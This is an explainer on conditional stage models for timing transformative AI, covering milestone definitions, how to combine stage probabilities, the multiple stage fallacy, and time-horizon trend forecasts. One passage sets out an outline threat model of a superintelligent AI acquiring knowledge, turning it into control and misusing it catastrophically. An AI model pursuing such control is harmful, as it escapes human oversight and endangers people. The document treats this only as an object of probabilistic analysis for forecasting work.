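# Conditional stage models for timing transformative AI, and how to revise them when the trigger could come abruptly

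## Stages, triggers and what the forecasts date

In a conditional stage model of AI progress, the forecaster estimates when a first milestone will arrive, and then how long each later milestone will take once the one before it has arrived. The first milestone is usually the automation of some part of AI research. It is the model's trigger, because forecasters expect it to speed up everything after it. The take-off is the period from the trigger to AI far beyond human ability.

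Interest in these models comes from the larger question of when AI will become transformative. In an influential 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, as AI with an impact at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. Stage models mostly date something narrower, the moment when a system with a certain ability exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and traces much of the apparent disagreement about dates to people dating different things. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a longer list of events that a "timeline" might date, including the first physical effects, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and visible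 takeover by AI. A forecast that AI will be able to do all AI research by some year therefore implies nothing definite about the economy in that year.

### Why forecasters split take-off into steps

The main reason is that the trigger changes the rate of progress. A forecaster can extend past trends with some confidence while humans do most of the research. Once AI does the research, the speed of progress depends on how good the AI already is, so the forecaster can no longer rely on those trends.

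The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a small forecasting group, uses the same formulas throughout but has three stages because new dynamics appear at certain milestones. The first stage lasts until coding is automated and depends on how fast AI gets better at long programming tasks. The second lasts until all AI research is automated and depends on how fast AI gets better at deciding which experiments to run. In the third, the outcome depends on whether the AI's judgement improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

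The evidence is also much better for some steps than for others. Benchmarks, staff surveys and company revenue all help to estimate when coding will be automated, but nobody has yet observed a take-off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on take-off speeds than on timelines, and that he did not expect much empirical evidence about take-off in the following year. Estimating the steps separately lets a reader accept one estimate and reject the next.

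A forecast of the trigger is a date, while a forecast of take-off speed is a duration. Two people can agree that AI will automate coding in 2028 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will then take nine months or fifteen years. The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse because authors often print durations as dates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave April 2028 as the median for superintelligence, but only assuming that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. They were forecasting a gap of about a year, with very wide error margins. Quoting April 2028 as their prediction leaves out the assumptions it depends on.

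### A short history

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 quantified a version of this argument. Davidson started, as Cotra had, from an estimate of the computation needed to train something comparable to a human brain. He then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do all of them. With his settings, the model gave 2040 for human-level AI. A retrospective quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when it was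 actually about 200%. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, combined a story with numerical forecasts. In the story, a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The supporting forecasts treated the date of the trigger and the speed of take-off in separate documents. In December 2025 the group replaced both with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole path at once and uses benchmark trends, rather than the brain, to estimate what automated coding requires. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, a shift the group attributed mostly to better modelling and less to new evidence. The group has revised its forecasts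 several times since. The podcaster Patel (2026) also reasons in steps in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, forecasting first when AI will match the best human AI researchers and then when it will match the best experts in every field. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion include Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

### The quantities behind the milestones

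A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The evaluation organisation METR produces the best-known series of time horizons, based on software tasks. For the same model, METR's 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

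Uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies people's output in some kind of work. With a coding uplift of 2, engineers finish their coding twice as fast. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up overall AI progress relative to the historical rate. The two can differ greatly because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of research code about a hundredfold but algorithmic progress only about fivefold, since people would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. An acceleration of 1.7 is therefore much more impressive than an uplift of 1.7.

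Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, the same hardware now supplies twice the effective compute. As the AI Futures Project pointed out in August 2026, nobody can work out how much computation an improvement has saved without an agreed measure of capability. When METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, they defined progress by the growth of effective compute, but still found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

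Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out its experiments faster, but experiments also use scarce computing power, which extra programmers cannot supply. Better taste makes fuller use of that computing power because the company learns more from each experiment.

### The milestone ladder

The table lists the tests that the AI Futures Project uses and the two from April 2025 that differ most from them. Each test is about what the AI could replace if it were dropped into the present day or into a leading company.

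| Milestone | Version | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | April 2025 | On 5% of the company's compute, runs 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each doing research coding 30 times as fast as its top coder |
| Automated Coder (AC) | December 2025 | On 5% of the company's compute, codes as productively without humans as the human coders would without AI |
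| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | April 2025 | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | December 2025 | On 1% of the company's compute, matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher; also passes the AC test |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | December 2025 | Exceeds the company's top researcher by twice the gap between its top and median researchers; also passes the AC test |
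| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | December 2025 | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2025 | Does the same, at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC more plainly as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

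For the SIAR "twice the gap" test, the forecasters convert a researcher's rank into standard deviations above the median, *s*, and require that *s*(SIAR) − *s*(top) = 2 × [*s*(top) − *s*(median)]. Since *s*(median) is zero, a SIAR must be three times as far above the median as the top researcher. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations up, the SIAR is at 9, a level that fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach. The forecasters ask readers to imagine sampling researchers from parallel Earths. That makes the milestone definite enough to use in a simulation, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a real system had passed it. The tests for AC and TED-AI are closer to things a company could try.

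SAR needs particular care because its definition changed. The April 2025 version required thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers as well as skill, but the December 2025 version dropped both requirements. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

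Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will match the best researchers in mid-2027 and reach thirtyfold speed and numbers early in 2028. Their SAR date is early 2028 under the old definition and mid-2027 under the new one, even though their beliefs haven't changed. The definition also matters when comparing the November 2026 forecast of SAR in 2027 with the *AI 2027* scenario, where SAR arrives in August 2027. The dates agree, but the November forecast uses the newer definition, which is easier to meet. Between August and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved from even odds of SAR before 2029 to a likely arrival in 2027. He made both forecasts after the definition changed, so the dropped requirements cannot explain the move.

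The AI Futures Project guarded against this problem when it compared its December 2025 model with the previous one. Its headline milestone was already AC, but it compared the models on SC, the somewhat stronger milestone used in the earlier forecast. The choice of milestone can shift survey forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition is fixed, changing how a question is framed can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

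### How to read a forecast distribution

Forecasters usually give a spread of dates. In December 2025 Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2085, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The 40% of probability between the 10th percentile and the median falls within five years, while the 40% between the median and the 90th percentile is spread over more than fifty. In a distribution with such a long right tail, the most likely single year, or mode, normally falls before the median.

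*AI 2027* is the standard example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but 2027 remained his most likely year. Other team members had later medians, and the same post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which events move faster than in about four-fifths of the futures the team considered. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team also kept the 2027 date because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

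He also described how a scenario built from the likeliest event at each point can be unlikely as a whole. If a drastic event has a constant 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, because in any given month it probably won't happen. Yet the event is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%).

Readers should also check whether a forecast date is a model's output or the forecaster's overall view. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, but his overall median was mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions.

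### "As fast as is technically feasible"

All these dates are now conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. The project admitted that this had been unclear before. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had given the matter little thought, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. In November, Lifland and colleagues similarly made their forecasts conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

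The group prefers the conditional question because it finds the answer more informative than a guess that also covers politics. That is reasonable, but anyone who wants to know what will actually happen still has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A reader who treats 60% as the overall probability is assuming that nobody will slow down, which the forecasters don't claim. The condition also affects how to score the forecasts later. If the date passes without SAR after a long pause in development, that is little evidence about whether the technical estimate was right.

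## Combining conditional estimates into one forecast

A forecaster with an estimate for every stage can multiply the conditional probabilities to get the chance that all the stages happen, or add the waiting times to get the date when the last one happens. People often confuse the two calculations because an estimate such as "a 70% chance of superintelligence within two years of the trigger" contains both a probability and a waiting time.

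### Multiplying probabilities

For three stages A, B and C, the product rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The rule is exact, and it holds whether or not the stages depend on each other. But each number has to be conditional on everything before it.

Suppose a forecaster gives the trigger a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it does, stage two has a 70% chance of following within two years, and if that happens, stage three has a 60% chance of following within two more. The chance that all three happen on this schedule is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21%.

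The 21% figure is the probability that every stage meets its own deadline. It is a lower bound on the probability of reaching stage three by the end of 2032, because other combinations of timings also get there by then. For example, the trigger could arrive early in 2027 and stage two could take three years, or the trigger could slip to late 2029 and the later stages could take a year each.

The true figure could be much higher, depending on how the waits are distributed. Assume that the clock starts at the beginning of 2027 and that the three waits are independent and exponential, meaning that the chance of arrival in the next month stays the same however long the wait has lasted (a constant hazard rate). The same three estimates then give about a 51% chance of stage three by the end of 2032:

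- 21 points come from futures in which every stage meets its deadline.
- 16 points come from futures in which the trigger arrives by the end of 2028 and a later stage overruns, but time saved elsewhere makes up for it.
- 14 points come from futures in which the trigger is late and the later stages are quick.

The forecaster who multiplied got less than half the right answer, even though all three inputs were correct.

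### Adding waiting times

The forecaster estimates the date of the last stage by adding the later waits to the trigger's date. Forecasters tend to publish medians, but the sum of the medians usually differs from the median of the total. Averages can be added, so two waits that average three years each will average six in total.

If two independent waits are exponentially distributed with medians of 2 years each, the median of their sum is about 4.8 years, not 4, and the chance that they total less than four years is only about 40%. The sum is skewed because a wait can overrun its median by ten years but can only undershoot it by two. With three such waits, the median total is about 7.7 years, not 6. Adding a published median for take-off to a published median for the trigger will therefore probably give too early a date, if the waits are independent and have long right tails.

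If the two waits always move together, so that a long first wait guarantees an equally long second one, the medians do add up to 4 years. But the forecast becomes less certain. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is about 1.5 to 11 years when the waits are independent and about 0.6 to 13 years when they move together.

Few distributions are easy to add by hand, so forecasters usually run a simulation. A program picks a trigger date at random from the forecast, picks a wait for each later stage, adds the waits to the date, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median forecast is the date by which half the runs have reached the last stage.

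Another reason Kokotajlo and Lifland used simulation is that the speed of research changes between one milestone and the next. For each gap, they estimated how long humans alone would take to make the necessary software improvements, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap. Their simulation moved gradually from the first speed to the second, which gave a distribution for the calendar time.

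Simulation doesn't improve the inputs. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which used simulation to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, has carried a disclaimer since December 2025 that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the median implied by those judgments, but would add no new evidence about AI.

### When stages depend on each other

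Suppose that each of three steps looks 60% likely. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.6³ = 21.6%.

Now suppose the forecaster is unsure about one underlying factor, such as how hard AI research is. The forecaster gives a 50% chance to an "easy" world, where each step has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance to a "hard" world, where each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone is still 60% likely, but the chance of all three is now (0.9³ + 0.3³) / 2 = 37.8%.

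The product rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each step on success at the earlier ones. Success at the first step raises the probability of the easy world from 50% to 75%, which makes the second step 75% likely. A second success raises the probability of the easy world to 90% and that of the third step to 84%, so the product is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 37.8%. A forecaster who assigns 60% to all three steps has failed to update on the earlier successes.

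This matters more in longer chains. With ten steps, the independent calculation gives 0.6%, while the two-world calculation gives about 17%.

Durations can depend on each other in the same way. If research turns out to be easier than expected, the trigger will probably come sooner and the take-off will probably be faster. Forecasters who estimate the two separately, as the *AI 2027* team did, can easily miss this connection. Simulating the whole path, as the AI Futures Project's newer model does, lets forecasters apply the same assumption about difficulty to both. But an early trigger would also arrive when companies have fewer chips, which could slow the later stages. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the dependence is can still put limits on the joint probability.

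Unlike conditional probabilities for successive stages, rival estimates of the same milestone should be averaged rather than multiplied. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each forecaster assigned weights to three methods of estimating when coding will be automated, and the model used the weights to produce one forecast. Suppose three equally weighted methods put the chance of automation by some date at 20%, 40% and 60%. The combined estimate is their average, 40%. Multiplying them would give 4.8%, which is meaningless here because all three methods estimate the chance of the same event.

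### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has argued that breaking an event into many stages often makes it look much less likely than it is. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. A blog post by jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his explanation and replies to it. Yudkowsky blames three habits:

- People use estimates that are not truly conditional. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier stages had really happened.
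- People miss alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.
- People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's example was election analyst Nate Silver's list of six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee. At even odds for each stage, Trump would have less than a 2% chance. But someone who had watched him survive five stages would have learned a lot about him and about Republican voters, and would probably give him better than even odds on the sixth.

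Reluctance to give high probabilities is enough by itself to make the combined forecast much too low. For a ten-step event to have a 50% chance, the steps must average about 93% each. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for a single step cannot get above 11% for the whole event, whatever the evidence.

Yudkowsky had also criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death through cryonics will one day be revived. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw no alternative route with a significant chance of success. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they implied a 75% chance of failure for other reasons.

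He still thinks the method is good in general, because it makes people think through what has to happen and counters their tendency to underestimate how long projects take. He notes that businesses routinely use it to predict what share of visitors will become customers, and that it works much better for them than guessing the overall rate directly.

The business example is good evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities works when the inputs are good. A shop can measure those inputs by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Forecasters can't do this for a take-off, since none has happened yet. They have to imagine the earlier stages succeeding, and Yudkowsky expects them to go wrong at that step.

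Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid. Critics who reject a long chain of estimates should be able to identify an estimate that isn't conditional on the earlier stages, a stage that isn't necessary, or a probability that is too close to 50%.

### A ten-step forecast for 2043

The best-known long chain about AI is in a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which set a demanding definition that required AI to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the cost limit to mean less than $25 an hour. They estimated ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps.

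| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail progress | 90% |
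| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The authors acknowledged that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low number, but argued that theirs was fair because the steps were general enough to cover many routes and because they had tried to condition each estimate properly. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today and would face a higher risk of war.

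The figure is low largely because of the deadline. In the discussion that followed, Sanders noted that the paper put the probability at 41% by 2100, and he offered a rough guess of 3% by 2053. He and Allyn-Feuer mostly thought transformative AGI would take longer than 20 years, not that it was impossible.

The paper gives all ten steps one deadline, which avoids the mistake in the 21% example, where each stage had its own. But a shared deadline makes the conditional probabilities harder to estimate. One commenter pointed out that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then when they do happen by then, they probably finish just before the deadline. That leaves little time afterwards for a war or depression to interfere, so the combined 62% chance of derailment looks too high. The authors replied that they meant disruptions along the way, which a project barely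 on track to meet the deadline would have no slack to absorb. That is a fair answer, but it makes the last five probabilities depend on how close to the deadline the first five steps finish.

The same commenter noticed that the war estimate relied heavily on Taiwan, where much of the world's chips are made. If chip production had already expanded massively, as the fifth step assumes, Taiwan would probably matter much less. The estimate was presented as conditional on that expansion but did not fully account for it. One author agreed that it might be too closely tied to today's distribution of production.

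The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more basic objection. He asked what event the 70% for war referred to, since a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. He thought forecasters should add up such difficulties, and that conditional probabilities don't solve the problem.

Suppose five independent quantities, such as the quality of algorithms and the supply of chips, are each equally likely to turn out above or below average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Multiplying the probabilities is right if AGI needs every quantity to pass its own threshold, but the total matters if strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms do reduce the computing power needed, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots, so his objection is strong for much of this list.

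Sanders answered that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, and that the cost estimate already covered a wide range of computing needs. This clarifies the numbers, but how much a war would delay AGI still depends on how good the algorithms are by then.

Christiano accepted Sanders's suggestion that they differed most on the rate at which AI improves itself, and that a high rate would make the paper's conditional probabilities look too low and too independent. That rate is also the central assumption of a stage model. Someone who expects it to be high would think low running costs much more than 16% likely once the algorithms exist, because AI could help to bring those costs down. Even so, raising both the 40% and the 16% to 80% would only increase the final estimate tenfold, to 4%. To get a high probability by 2043, a critic would also have to disagree about several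 other steps or reject the structure.

The commenter also preferred to leave regulation out, much as the newer take-off forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasts show how timelines would change under different policies, since officials can learn little from a single probability about the effect of their choices.

### Alternative routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed events that could derail AI progress but none that could put it back on track. A commenter suggested adding "rerailments", such as an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that increases investment in it, or an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs. Giving each of three such events a 5% chance of success raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. One of the authors agreed that including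 these events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

When a forecast is this low, even unlikely alternatives can account for most of it. But the 5% figures were only illustrative, and the commenter acknowledged that it is much harder to get AI back on schedule when it is decades behind than to delay it.

A chain can also have alternative routes built into it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives six conditions that would together be enough for AI to gain catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks:

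1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns knowledge into control.
5. With enough knowledge and control, it is capable of catastrophe.
6. It quickly misuses that capability.

The third condition only matters if the AI lacks the knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that it already knows enough and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance that it learns quickly. The chance of meeting the knowledge requirement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. Multiplying 30% by 40%, as if both conditions had to hold, would give 12%. The fifth condition hardly lowers the probability, because it follows from the ones before it. The number of conditions is therefore a poor guide to how unlikely the outcome is. And since Luuk presents them as sufficient, not necessary, the probability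 of the whole chain would be a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, which could also come about more slowly.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing alternatives can lead to the opposite mistake. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who is reluctant to assign any route less than 10% can make almost anything look likely by listing more routes. The routes may also fail together. If AI research is very hard, then a race, a boom and an early AGI might all fail to produce transformative AI by 2043.

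Stage models of take-off are less likely to miss routes to the final milestone, because later milestones mostly include the earlier ones. An AI that is vastly better than humans at everything is also better at coding, so there is hardly any way to reach superintelligence without also having automated coding. However, one system could pass several milestones at once, so the model has to allow some of the waits between milestones to be close to zero.

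### Plausible steps and implausible stories

Some critics of detailed scenarios worry about the opposite error, which Lifland also described. Each step in a story can be plausible even though the whole story is very unlikely. If a scenario contains ten details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Readers tend to overlook this because details make a story easier to picture. Psychologists call it the "conjunction fallacy" when people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer claim it includes.

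When Lifland discussed *AI 2027* on AXRP, he said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working through specific possibilities in detail is still valuable, even if each one is unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the details in *AI 2027* can show that the story as a whole is unlikely, but it is a poor guide to whether superintelligence will arrive by a given date. If two companies automated coding together, instead of just one, the story would be wrong, but superintelligence could arrive just as soon. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive should include only the stages it requires.

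The complaint applies fully to those stages. If a forecaster calls three necessary stages "likely", meaning that each has a 70% chance if the earlier ones occur, the chance of all three is 34%, so the forecaster should expect the chain to fail even though each stage is likely.

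## Estimating when the trigger arrives

Forecasters usually date the trigger by extending a trend. The method has five steps:

1. Choose an indicator that rises as AI gets better at the work in question.
2. Fit a curve to its past values.
3. Decide what value it would have when the trigger arrives.
4. Extend the curve to that value and read off the date.
5. Replace each number with a range and run a simulation.

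Past data mostly help with fitting the curve. Choosing the trigger value requires a judgement about AI that doesn't exist yet, and extending the curve requires an assumption about its future shape.

The AI Futures Model originally estimated when AC would arrive using only time horizons. In August 2026 the forecasters added coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue because, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the original method had "huge weaknesses".

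### Time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for an AI model's chance of success at each task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Plotting models' horizons against their release dates gives the trend.

For the AI 2027 forecast of April 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the doubling times of about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

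Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the horizon that a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the humans were highly motivated top experts. He required a much longer horizon on METR's tests because they differ from those conditions.

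Ten years is 80 times as long as 1.5 months, a difference of 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at their assumed pace. Lifland's own range covers about 14 doublings, or more than five years. Better measurements of today's models would do little to narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how performance on METR's tasks relates to real work. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

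Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons treats every doubling as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps are unequal. He re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty for AI to vary more freely with human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would grow rapidly in the easier range without an equally large gain in ability.

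Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task collection in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast pace largely to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and argued that companies could not keep multiplying their spending on it for long. One reader thought the 80% horizon had already returned to slower growth, though the 50% horizon had not. A forecaster could therefore get different trends from the same models by choosing a different success rate.

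METR was also running out of long tasks. It warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Even ignoring the difference between 50% and 80% horizons, 16 hours is about four doublings short of Jurkovic's requirement and ten short of Lifland's.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A horizon based mainly on checkable tasks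 can therefore keep growing while models still cannot do important parts of research.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. He says the horizon at an 80% success rate for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This data is more relevant to AC than any benchmark, but it covers only a few months, and the tasks that staff give AI may differ from the hardest ones it could do. He used little data from Anthropic, which had released less detail.

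### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic also assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the trend. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings on the superexponential curve take

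T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T / 0.1. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table shows when each curve reaches the required horizons if it starts from 15 minutes in March 2025. It leaves out any speed-up from AI helping with research and the extra time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

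| Required horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months: December 2028 | 29 months: August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months: April 2031 | 37 months: April 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months: December 2028 |

The superexponential curve reaches infinity by the time the exponential one reaches a horizon of 1.5 months. Estimates of the required horizon differ widely, but the choice matters much less on the superexponential curve. Moving from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's delays the estimated arrival by 8 months, compared with 28 on the exponential curve.

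In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a detailed critique. He objected that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so it would be the same even if today's horizon were a nanosecond. A Reddit user changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

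titotal also complained that the forecasters had fixed the reduction at exactly 10%, with little justification and no range around it. He fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, he argued, past horizons could not tell a forecaster which to believe.

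He then extended the forecast's formula for AI's effect on research back to 2022. It gave a speed-up factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic, however, had estimated that they made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this result to a bug. They meant to subtract 1 from the present and future speed-ups before interpolating, but the code interpolated between the speed-ups themselves. If the speed-up is 1.1 today and 8.5 at SC, the intended method gives 1.87 halfway, while the code gave 3.06. Correcting the bug made the median for SC about nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller fixes by Lifland and Kokotajlo, moved Lifland's time-horizon result from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about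 30%.

They didn't give up the superexponential curve. They now thought they should have given it more than 45%, for two main reasons:

- An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because METR measures length in human time. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
- Long projects rely heavily on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

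Lifland illustrated the argument about infinite horizons by imagining human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of completing a very long task, a hundred independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. The sped-up programmers could therefore achieve an 80% success rate on tasks of any length, provided they could recognise a success and the chance per attempt never fell much below 2%.

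They replied to the nanosecond objection that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the ease of each doubling depends on the AI's ability, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the same curve.

That answers the objection to the formula but does not settle the timing, because horizons could grow exponentially until AI is nearly superhuman and only then shoot up. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, longer than the 16 hours METR could then measure reliably. Fithian found that within the measured range, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes, so the longer tasks in that range show no clear sign that doublings get easier.

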